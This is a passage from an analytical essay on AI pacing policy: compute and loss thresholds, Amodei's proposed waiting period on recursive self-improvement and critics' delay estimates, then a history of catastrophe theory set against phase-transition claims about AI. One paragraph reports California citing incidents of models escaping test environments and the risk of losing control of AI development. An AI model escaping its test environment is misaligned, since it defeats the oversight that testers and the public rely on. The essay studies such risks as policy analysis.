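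SB 53 would probably still cover Anthropic. A reply to backslashN points out that Kaplan's statement does not rule out that the largest models used more compute. Under the law, anyone who has trained or started to train a single model above the threshold is a frontier developer. But the duties for a particular model, such as publishing a report when it is released, would not apply to models below the threshold.

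backslashN is more worried about international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If 10²⁶ operations are enough for a frontier model, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could train one in about 290 days, and inspectors would have to watch many more sites than if it took ten times as much.

Lowering the threshold also has costs. In October 2026 David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, criticised a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill would classify models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. Sacks argued that it would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, and that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold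 Could Raise Costs* (2026) put leading models at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's figure, published two days later, implies that most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times the threshold. That makes 10²⁵ seem more reasonable as a threshold for capable models, but it does not address Sacks's objection about costs.

### Limits on loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a certain milestone. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so a limit on loss, unlike a limit on operations, would not allow more capable models as algorithms improve.

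It has other weaknesses. OpenAI's published losses come from a private sample of its own code, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham note, so other companies cannot place their models on the same curve. A lower loss also does not always mean a more capable model. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 on AECI to o3's 149, according to Radar Digital. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment risks.

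Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think limiting perplexity would do some good but less than other measures, partly because companies could game the limit. They point out that an extremely capable model could be built without the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text worse and so appear less capable than it is.

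### A waiting period for self-improvement

Amodei also proposed requiring a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic would voluntarily start with 14 days, which could increase over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

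Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement is a broad spectrum, from AI that filters training data to AI that builds its successor without human involvement, though people often treat it as binary. He wants to draw a line somewhere on that spectrum, and the proposal does not assume a critical point. He calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

Critics mostly object that the wait is too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both analyses use models from the AI Futures Project,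 so they don't independently confirm each other. Amodei had written in September that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it provided an extra year or two, which is far longer than any of these estimated delays.

The total delay is longer than a single waiting period because the wait applies to each new model. Gould and Bostock explain that it is still only a few months because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Delayed neutrons slowed Fermi's pile because prompt neutrons alone could not sustain the reaction. A waiting period would have a comparable effect only if research could not keep accelerating with the older models.

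Regulators would also have to define "significantly greater capabilities". Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units like degrees Celsius, so the size of a leap depends on the measure. A company might improve its models in many small steps, none of them counted as significant. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement.

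### Which measures need a sharp change

Almost all of these measures can be justified without a phase transition. Continued testing makes sense whenever a model might have undiscovered abilities. The waiting period makes sense if AI speeds up AI research and people need time to study each new model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei similarly argues that capabilities are improving faster than the work on preventing risks. That concern would apply even if progress were perfectly smooth.

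California's 2026 announcement "Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger" recommends independent testing at every stage, a state power to order emergency shutdowns, and authority to cap recursive self-improvement. It justifies these measures by citing incidents in which models escaped test environments and the risk of losing control of AI development. The authority to cap self-improvement rests on a prediction, but a gradual loss of control would justify it as much as a sudden one.

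Even the case for a pause does not depend on AI abilities rising sharply. Lifland wants AI research to stop as soon as possible because he thinks learning to align superintelligent AI will take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree about how long alignment research will take and what other countries would do, and measuring how steeply abilities rise would not settle either question.

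Sharp changes in capability matter most for policies that test models at fixed intervals, because they make those policies weaker. The narrower the range over which a change happens, the more likely scheduled tests are to miss it, so a company that expects sharp changes should test more often, use forecasts or keep a larger safety margin. Lawmakers who set a compute threshold would need capabilities to change sharply there only if they treated every model below it as safe. If they use the threshold to choose which models to examine, a rough link between compute and risk is enough, though Kaplan's figures suggest that this link is getting looser.

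Uncertainty alone cannot determine how strict a rule should be. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an evidence dilemma in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies and acting late may leave people exposed to serious harm. They defend SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later decisions. Sudden changes in capability would strengthen the case for acting early, because less of that evidence would arrive in time.

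### The five tests

Training compute is a known control parameter that developers can vary deliberately. But the amount needed for a given ability changes with data and algorithms, so a legal threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations does not correspond to a fixed level of ability. Effective compute corrects for these changes only as well as companies can measure it.

Safety frameworks specify the order parameter better than most of the research does, because companies name the dangerous capabilities before they test for them. One reasonable order parameter is how much a model increases novices' success in a simulated attack, since this is about zero for a model that gives no useful help.

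Lawmakers set the legal thresholds at round numbers that would cover the largest models, without deriving them from a theory of when models become dangerous. Both laws provide for revising the thresholds. No policy described here relies on evidence that a change becomes sharper in larger systems.

The frameworks give a separate argument for the danger. A model that helps a novice carry out a biological attack is dangerous whether the ability developed over a tenfold or a thousandfold increase in compute. The size of the increase affects only how many tests a company can run before the model acquires the ability.

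## Catastrophe theory in the 1970s

The mathematicians René Thom and Christopher Zeeman promoted a general theory of sudden change fifty years before researchers began to describe jumps in language models as phase transitions. Thom set it out in a 1972 book, and Zeeman named it "catastrophe theory" and applied it to aggression in dogs, stock markets, wars and prison riots. The theory became famous within a few years and then lost most of its reputation outside mathematics, although its central theorem was correct.

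### Thom's seven forms

Thom studied systems that settle where a smooth function, called the potential, is lowest, as a ball settles at the bottom of a valley. A few outside factors slowly reshape the valley. Usually the lowest point shifts a little and the system follows it. Occasionally the valley disappears, and the system jumps to another, which may be far away. In this theory, a catastrophe is a jump of this kind, and it need not be harmful. Zeeman's April 1976 Scientific American article, *Catastrophe Theory*, counts falling asleep and waking up as catastrophes.

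Thom showed that if no more than four factors control the potential, such breakdowns take only seven basic forms, apart from special cases that the slightest disturbance would destroy:

| Form | Controlling factors | Behaviour variables | Leading terms of the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | 1 | x³ |
| Cusp | 2 | 1 | x⁴ |
| Swallowtail | 3 | 1 | x⁵ |
| Butterfly | 4 | 1 | x⁶ |
| Hyperbolic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ + y³ |
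| Elliptic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ − xy² |
| Parabolic umbilic | 4 | 2 | x²y + y⁴ |

The third column explains much of the theory's appeal. A brain has billions of neurons, but if Thom's conditions hold, one or two variables are enough to describe how it jumps from one state to another. However, the list of forms is short only when there are few factors. *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser 2003) gives eleven forms for five factors and infinitely many for six or more.

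The theorem determines the shape of a breakdown only close to the point where it happens, and only up to smooth stretching and bending of the axes. It does not determine where that point is, or which measurable quantities act as the controlling factors.

### The cusp

Most applications used the cusp, whose potential is

V(x) = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx

Here x describes the system's behaviour, and a and b are the two controlling factors. The system can rest only where the slope of V is zero, which means that

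x³ − ax − b = 0

This equation has either one solution or three. When there are three, the outer two are valleys and the middle one is the hilltop between them. A valley disappears when it merges with the hilltop, which happens when x also satisfies 3x² = a. Combining the two equations gives 4a³ = 27b².

When a = 3, the jumps therefore come at b = 2 and b = −2. The table follows the system as b slowly rises and then falls again:

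| b | x while b rises | x while b falls |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −2 | −2.00 | 1.00, then jumps to −2.00 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 2 | −1.00, then jumps to 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

When b is between −2 and 2, the state depends on whether b entered that range from above or below, which is called hysteresis. When a = −3, there are no jumps, and x rises smoothly from −0.60 to 0.60 as b goes from −2 to 2. Zeeman called b the normal factor and a the splitting factor, because increasing a moves the two possible states further apart.

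The mean-field magnet is an example of a cusp near its critical temperature Tc. Adding an external field B to its free energy gives the cusp equation, with a = 3(Tc − T)/T and b = 3B/T. At T = 0.9 Tc, the formula for the jumps gives a field of 0.022 Tc, which agrees with the spinodal point in the first section.

Zeeman also rewrote van der Waals's equation for liquids and gases as a cusp, but he had to change the rule for when the system jumps. A liquid ordinarily boils when the valley representing the gas becomes deeper than the one representing the liquid, before the liquid's valley vanishes. The cusp is also inaccurate very close to the critical point, where it implies that the difference in density between liquid and gas shrinks as the square root of the distance from the critical temperature. In real fluids, the difference shrinks as roughly the cube root.

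### Dogs, markets and a prison

Following the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, Zeeman measured a dog's rage by how far it opened its mouth or bared its teeth, and its fear by how far it flattened its ears. The behaviour variable ran from retreat through cowering, neutrality, growling and snarling to attack. If an enraged dog becomes steadily more frightened, it keeps attacking until the upper state vanishes, then suddenly flees. A frightened dog that becomes angrier suddenly attacks. A dog that is both very angry and very frightened either attacks or flees and is unlikely to remain neutral.

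The article gives no measurements of real dogs. Its measure of rage also overlaps with the behaviour that rage is meant to predict, since a snarling dog is by definition baring its teeth.

Zeeman made a more testable prediction about fish that defend a nest. A fish that flees from an intruder should turn and fight at a certain distance from its nest, while a fish that chases an intruder should give up at a greater distance. Both distances should depend on the intruder's size. Researchers could measure these distances on a coral reef, though a positive result would be stronger evidence for hysteresis in general than for the cusp.

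In the stock market model, which Zeeman first published in 1974, the behaviour variable is how fast prices are rising or falling. The normal factor is excess demand for stock. The splitting factor is the influence of speculators, who buy because prices are rising, relative to that of investors who buy because a share looks cheap. When there are many speculators, a slight loss of demand can make a rising market crash. The crash drives speculators away, which lowers the splitting factor, so the market recovers smoothly.

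Zeeman concluded that a larger share of speculators would make a crash more severe. In the formula, the size of the fall is √(3a), where a is the splitting factor, so quadrupling a doubles the fall. Nobody could check this without a scale for a, and Zeeman wrote only that a "might be related" to the share of stock that speculators hold.

Zeeman did use records to model the 1972 riots at Gartree, an English prison. According to Rosser, the model measured "alienation" by adding up punishment and segregation, and "tension" by adding up sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. These may have been the figures available, but the sums are hard to justify. An outbreak of influenza would count as a rise in tension, and one welfare visit would count as much as one sick prisoner.

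The most ambitious model, which Zeeman developed with the psychotherapist J. Hevesi, concerned anorexia. It used the butterfly catastrophe, with four factors: hunger, abnormal attitudes to food, loss of self-control (measured by weight loss) and reassurance. In the model, patients who alternated between fasting and gorging were jumping between two states, and reassurance during a trance was supposed to create a third state that led back to normal eating. Zeeman reported that in a survey of 1,000 patients, only Hevesi's said they had been completely cured. The survey is evidence about the therapy, or about which patients Hevesi saw, but it does not test the model's geometry.

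### A language for the inexact sciences

The press took up the theory quickly. Science News ran an early feature, *Catastrophe Theory*, in 1974, followed by New Scientist in 1975 and Newsweek in January 1976. Britannica's yearbook for 1977 carried a special supplement on it. Zeeman spoke about its applications at the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1974, and thousands of copies of notes from his Warwick course circulated around the world.

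Zeeman encouraged high expectations for catastrophe theory. His Scientific American article opens with Newton, Maxwell and Einstein, whose differential equations describe smooth change, and then offers catastrophe theory for everything that changes abruptly. He wrote that its most important uses might be in biology and the social sciences, where it could supply the mathematical language they had lacked. He also claimed that a catastrophe must describe any process in which a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect. Szpiro (2006), in *The Crash of Catastrophe Theory*, recalls that the theory was meant to help people explain, predict and even avert disasters.

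Rosser speculates that catastrophe theory became popular partly because oil and food prices had just risen steeply and radical political movements were active, so the idea that huge changes could come suddenly appealed to many people. He also suggests, half seriously, that "catastrophe" is a milder word in French, where even a social blunder can be called a catastrophe.

### The attack

In 1977 Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann published *Claims and accomplishments of applied catastrophe theory* in Nature. They criticized the theory's applications for "incorrect reasoning, far-fetched assumptions, erroneous consequences, and exaggerated claims". Critics objected especially to the Gartree study, saying that its variables were arbitrary and its statistics improper. Rosser, who defends the theory elsewhere, thinks most of this criticism was valid.

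The critics also argued that qualitative models, such as the one of the dog, were too vague to be useful, while the quantitative ones in the social sciences were badly fitted to data. Part of the trouble is that the theorem allows smooth stretching of the axes, so the curve 4a³ = 27b² is not a prediction about rage and fear in any particular units. Stretching does preserve the curve's sharp tip, near which the region with two possible states widens as the 3/2 power of the distance from the tip. Checking that would take many precise measurements close to the tip, which one prison's records could not provide.

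Sussmann and Zahler went further and argued that many different surfaces can fit any set of points, so local data can never confirm the shape of the whole surface. Rosser replies that this would rule out testing any nonlinear model in economics. He is right that their conclusion is too strong, but a model with an adjustable surface still needs more data than a straight line does.

Sussmann and Zahler's *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (1978) concentrated on a model of war by Zeeman and Carlos Isnard. The model's controlling factors are the threat to a nation and the cost of fighting. When both are high, public opinion splits into hawks and doves, and a government that follows opinion may suddenly declare war or surrender. Sussmann and Zahler argued that such models only restate that sudden changes exist. This is also a strong objection to the dog model,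 because Zeeman deduced its pleated surface from the assumption that an angry, frightened dog will either attack or flee, which already largely contains the jump.

The most technical objection was that the applications invoked a theorem whose conditions they did not meet. The theorem requires a potential, and few social systems have one that anybody can write down. It also requires the system to move downhill on that potential, which excludes time as a controlling factor. The mathematician John Guckenheimer had pointed this out in 1973, but many applications used time this way anyway. Zeeman acknowledged that the theorem did not cover the whole brain, because brain waves are repeating cycles and not states of rest. He thought the seven forms could still meaningfully model some brain activity.

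Sussmann and Zahler added that the applications used no deep mathematics, and that simpler tools would do as well. Their argument against the stock market model was weaker. They called the model unscientific because its speculators did not have rational expectations, meaning they did not make the best possible use of available information.

Others also criticised catastrophe theory. Gina Kolata reported the dispute in Science in 1977 under a headline about the emperor having no clothes. The mathematician Smale (1978), who had been in close contact with Thom and Zeeman earlier in the decade, harshly reviewed Zeeman's collected papers. Vladimir Arnold, who had extended Thom's classification, wrote of the theory's "mysticism". Thom had invited this charge by writing in 1975 that the theory favoured a view of the universe as a continual battle between archetypes.

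### The replies

Nature printed several letters in reply, including *In support of catastrophe theory* by the physicist Berry (1977). Zahler (1978) answered them in *Catastrophe theory reply*. Poston (1978), a former student of Zeeman's, wrote in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes* that the letters had exposed many errors and misquotations in the attack, and that Zahler's answer contained new ones. An anonymous satire of the two critics appeared in 1979 under the names Fussbudget and Snarler. The complaint about misquotation is fair, but correcting the quotations would not supply the potential function that a catastrophe model of a prison needs.

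Zeeman had anticipated the demand for tests. In 1976 he wrote that the models of behaviour were descriptive and could not yet explain anything, and that only experiments over the following decade would show the method's value. He also reported that two laboratories appeared to have confirmed some of his predictions about how embryos develop. This was a reasonable position for a young theory, but it fits poorly with his claim that a catastrophe must describe every abrupt effect of a gradual cause.

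Some defenders developed proper statistical methods. Loren Cobb devised a way to fit cusps to data with more than one peak, and in 1986 two economists used it on American inflation from 1957 to 1983. They located the tip of the cusp at about 7 per cent unemployment and 7 per cent expected inflation. In their account, the economy jumped to the upper state in 1973–74, came down, jumped again at the end of 1977, and descended gradually after 1980 by going around the tip. This was an improvement on Gartree, but the economists fitted the model to jumps that had already happened, and Rosser calls its underlying economics ad hoc.

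Thom responded to the problem of time by saying that a catastrophe could be part of a larger system that did include time, provided the two fitted together in the right way. Rosser notes that this fit is very difficult to establish in practice.

Thom eventually gave up the practical claims. In 1983 he wrote that the main criticism of the models' usefulness was "in essence well founded", but he defended the theory as a way to understand reality and classify similar situations. In *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, Boutot (1993) likewise grants that the practical results were limited and values the theory as a philosophy of nature. This defence may satisfy philosophers, but it does not help prison governors predict riots.

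### Where the theory works

Light satisfies Thom's conditions. When a curved surface reflects or bends light, the rays crowd together along bright lines called caustics, such as the pointed curve that sunlight makes in a cup of coffee. Berry explains why the conditions hold in *Catastrophes and Waves*, a short memoir of 1990. By Fermat's principle, the light's travel time serves as the potential. The controlling factors are the coordinates of the point where the light arrives, and the behaviour variable is the point on the cup where it was reflected. Near the tip of the bright curve, three rays pass through each point inside the curve and one through each point outside, just as the cusp equation has three solutions or one.

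The classification is informative for caustics because nobody has to choose the variables. Space has three dimensions, so the forms that need three controlling factors (the swallowtail and two of the umbilics) can appear only at isolated points, and no other forms appear at such points. The forms also survive small disturbances, which is why the lines of light on the floor of a swimming pool keep the same types of corner while the water moves. Berry then calculated the fine wave patterns around caustics with good accuracy and confirmed new predictions by experiment. George Airy had worked out the pattern for the fold in 1838 and Trevor Pearcey that for the cusp in 1946, but the classification showed which others to expect.

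Buckling is just as clear a case. If someone squeezes a strip of cardboard from its ends until it bows upwards, then presses down on the middle, the strip snaps the other way. Compression is the splitting factor, the load is the normal factor, and the potential is the elastic energy, which engineers can calculate. Zahler and Sussmann accepted that the theory could work in structural mechanics, because its models there follow from physical laws.

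| Application | Controlling factors | Behaviour variable | Source of the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caustic | Position in space | Where the ray was reflected | Travel time of light |
| Beam | Compression and load | Height of the middle | Elastic energy |
| Dog | Mouth and ears | Retreat to attack | Assumed to exist in the brain |
| Stock market | Excess demand and speculators' share | Speed at which prices change | No known law |
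| Prison | Sums of prison records | Disorder | No known law |

Ecology is an intermediate case. In 1986, Carl Walters used a fold to study how many trout people could catch in the Great Lakes without causing a collapse. A lot of later work on fisheries and polluted lakes, including some of the research on early warnings, relies on folds and cusps without mentioning catastrophe theory. For instance, Florian Wagener used a condition from Thom's book in a 2003 model of lake pollution without naming the theory.

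### Whether economists threw out too much

Rosser argued in a 2007 journal article that economists overreacted by abandoning the theory almost entirely, although some models met its mathematical conditions, including several of trade between regions. Zeeman's model, the best-known economic example, had also been rejected for a poor reason. In 1977 most financial economists assumed that all traders were rational, so including speculators looked like a mistake. After the Dow Jones index fell 22 per cent on 19 October 1987, models with several kinds of trader became respectable. By the early 2000s, economists were increasingly citing Zeeman's model.

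This vindicates Zeeman's view of traders more than his mathematics. As Rosser says, few of the newer models use catastrophe theory explicitly, and many produce jumps without meeting its conditions. A cusp model had been available for thirteen years before the 1987 crash, but no one could have calculated the date from it. Rosser concludes, more modestly and persuasively, that economists should use the theory where its conditions hold, as mathematicians always have.

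### The comparison with AI

Claims about jumps in AI often have the same weakness as the Gartree model, which is how people choose the variables. The curves that researchers picked out of BIG-Bench are an example. But AI researchers can score the same answers in another way and retrain the models if they still have doubts, whereas nobody could repeat 1972 at Gartree with fewer punishments to see whether the result changed.

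The criticism that catastrophe theory restated the obvious also applies to the language of phase transitions in AI. Wei and colleagues made surprise part of their definition of a phase transition, so calling a surprising jump a phase transition doesn't explain it. Later work on metrics, training losses and circuits offered explanations, and most of that work would be just as informative without the term.

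Guckenheimer's objection about time applies almost word for word to studies that use training steps as the control parameter. Training does move roughly downhill on a known function, the loss, whereas no such function was known for the prisons that catastrophe theory was used to model. But catastrophe theory also assumes that the system settles before the controlling factors change much, which a network in training seldom does. Caveats about loose language, like Hennick and Corlouer's, may not help much, since Zeeman's caveat about brain waves did little to restrain the enthusiasm for catastrophe theory.

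AI researchers can look inside their systems, as Nanda and colleagues did with a network trained on modular addition, whereas Zeeman had to assume that a dog's brain contained the states his model required. Some thresholds in AI can also be derived from theory, such as the one Lavie and colleagues calculated for the copy head, which is much more like the threshold at which a beam buckles than like those in the Gartree study.

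These advantages belong mainly to small networks that learn simple tasks. The sharp left turn has no agreed variables and only one historical precedent, so it is more like the model of the dog. The intelligence explosion falls between the two, because r has a definition and some data, though the estimates are poor.

Catastrophe theory also shows a limit of the third test, which checks whether a change sharpens with system size. A strip of cardboard snaps abruptly without any limit of infinite size, because random disturbances are tiny compared with the forces on it. An AI system could likewise change abruptly, at a calculable threshold, without undergoing a phase transition. Failing the third test is a reason not to call a change a phase transition, but the change may still be sudden.

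Catastrophe theory shows that a correct theorem, eminent mathematicians and years of favourable publicity can accompany applications that explain very little. The scientific standing of a borrowed term is therefore poor evidence for a claim that uses it. The theory explained the buckling of a beam but not prison riots because the theorem's conditions held only for the beam, and people could have checked those conditions before any riot or crash.

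The failure of catastrophe theory cannot show that the claims about AI are false. However weak its models were, the prisoners at Gartree did riot and the stock market did crash in 1987. One failure also doesn't show how often borrowed mathematics fails. Gardner's borrowed methods gave the right storage capacity for a perceptron. Anyone who cites only catastrophe theory has picked a case because it failed, the same mistake that Boettiger and Hastings found in research on warning signals.
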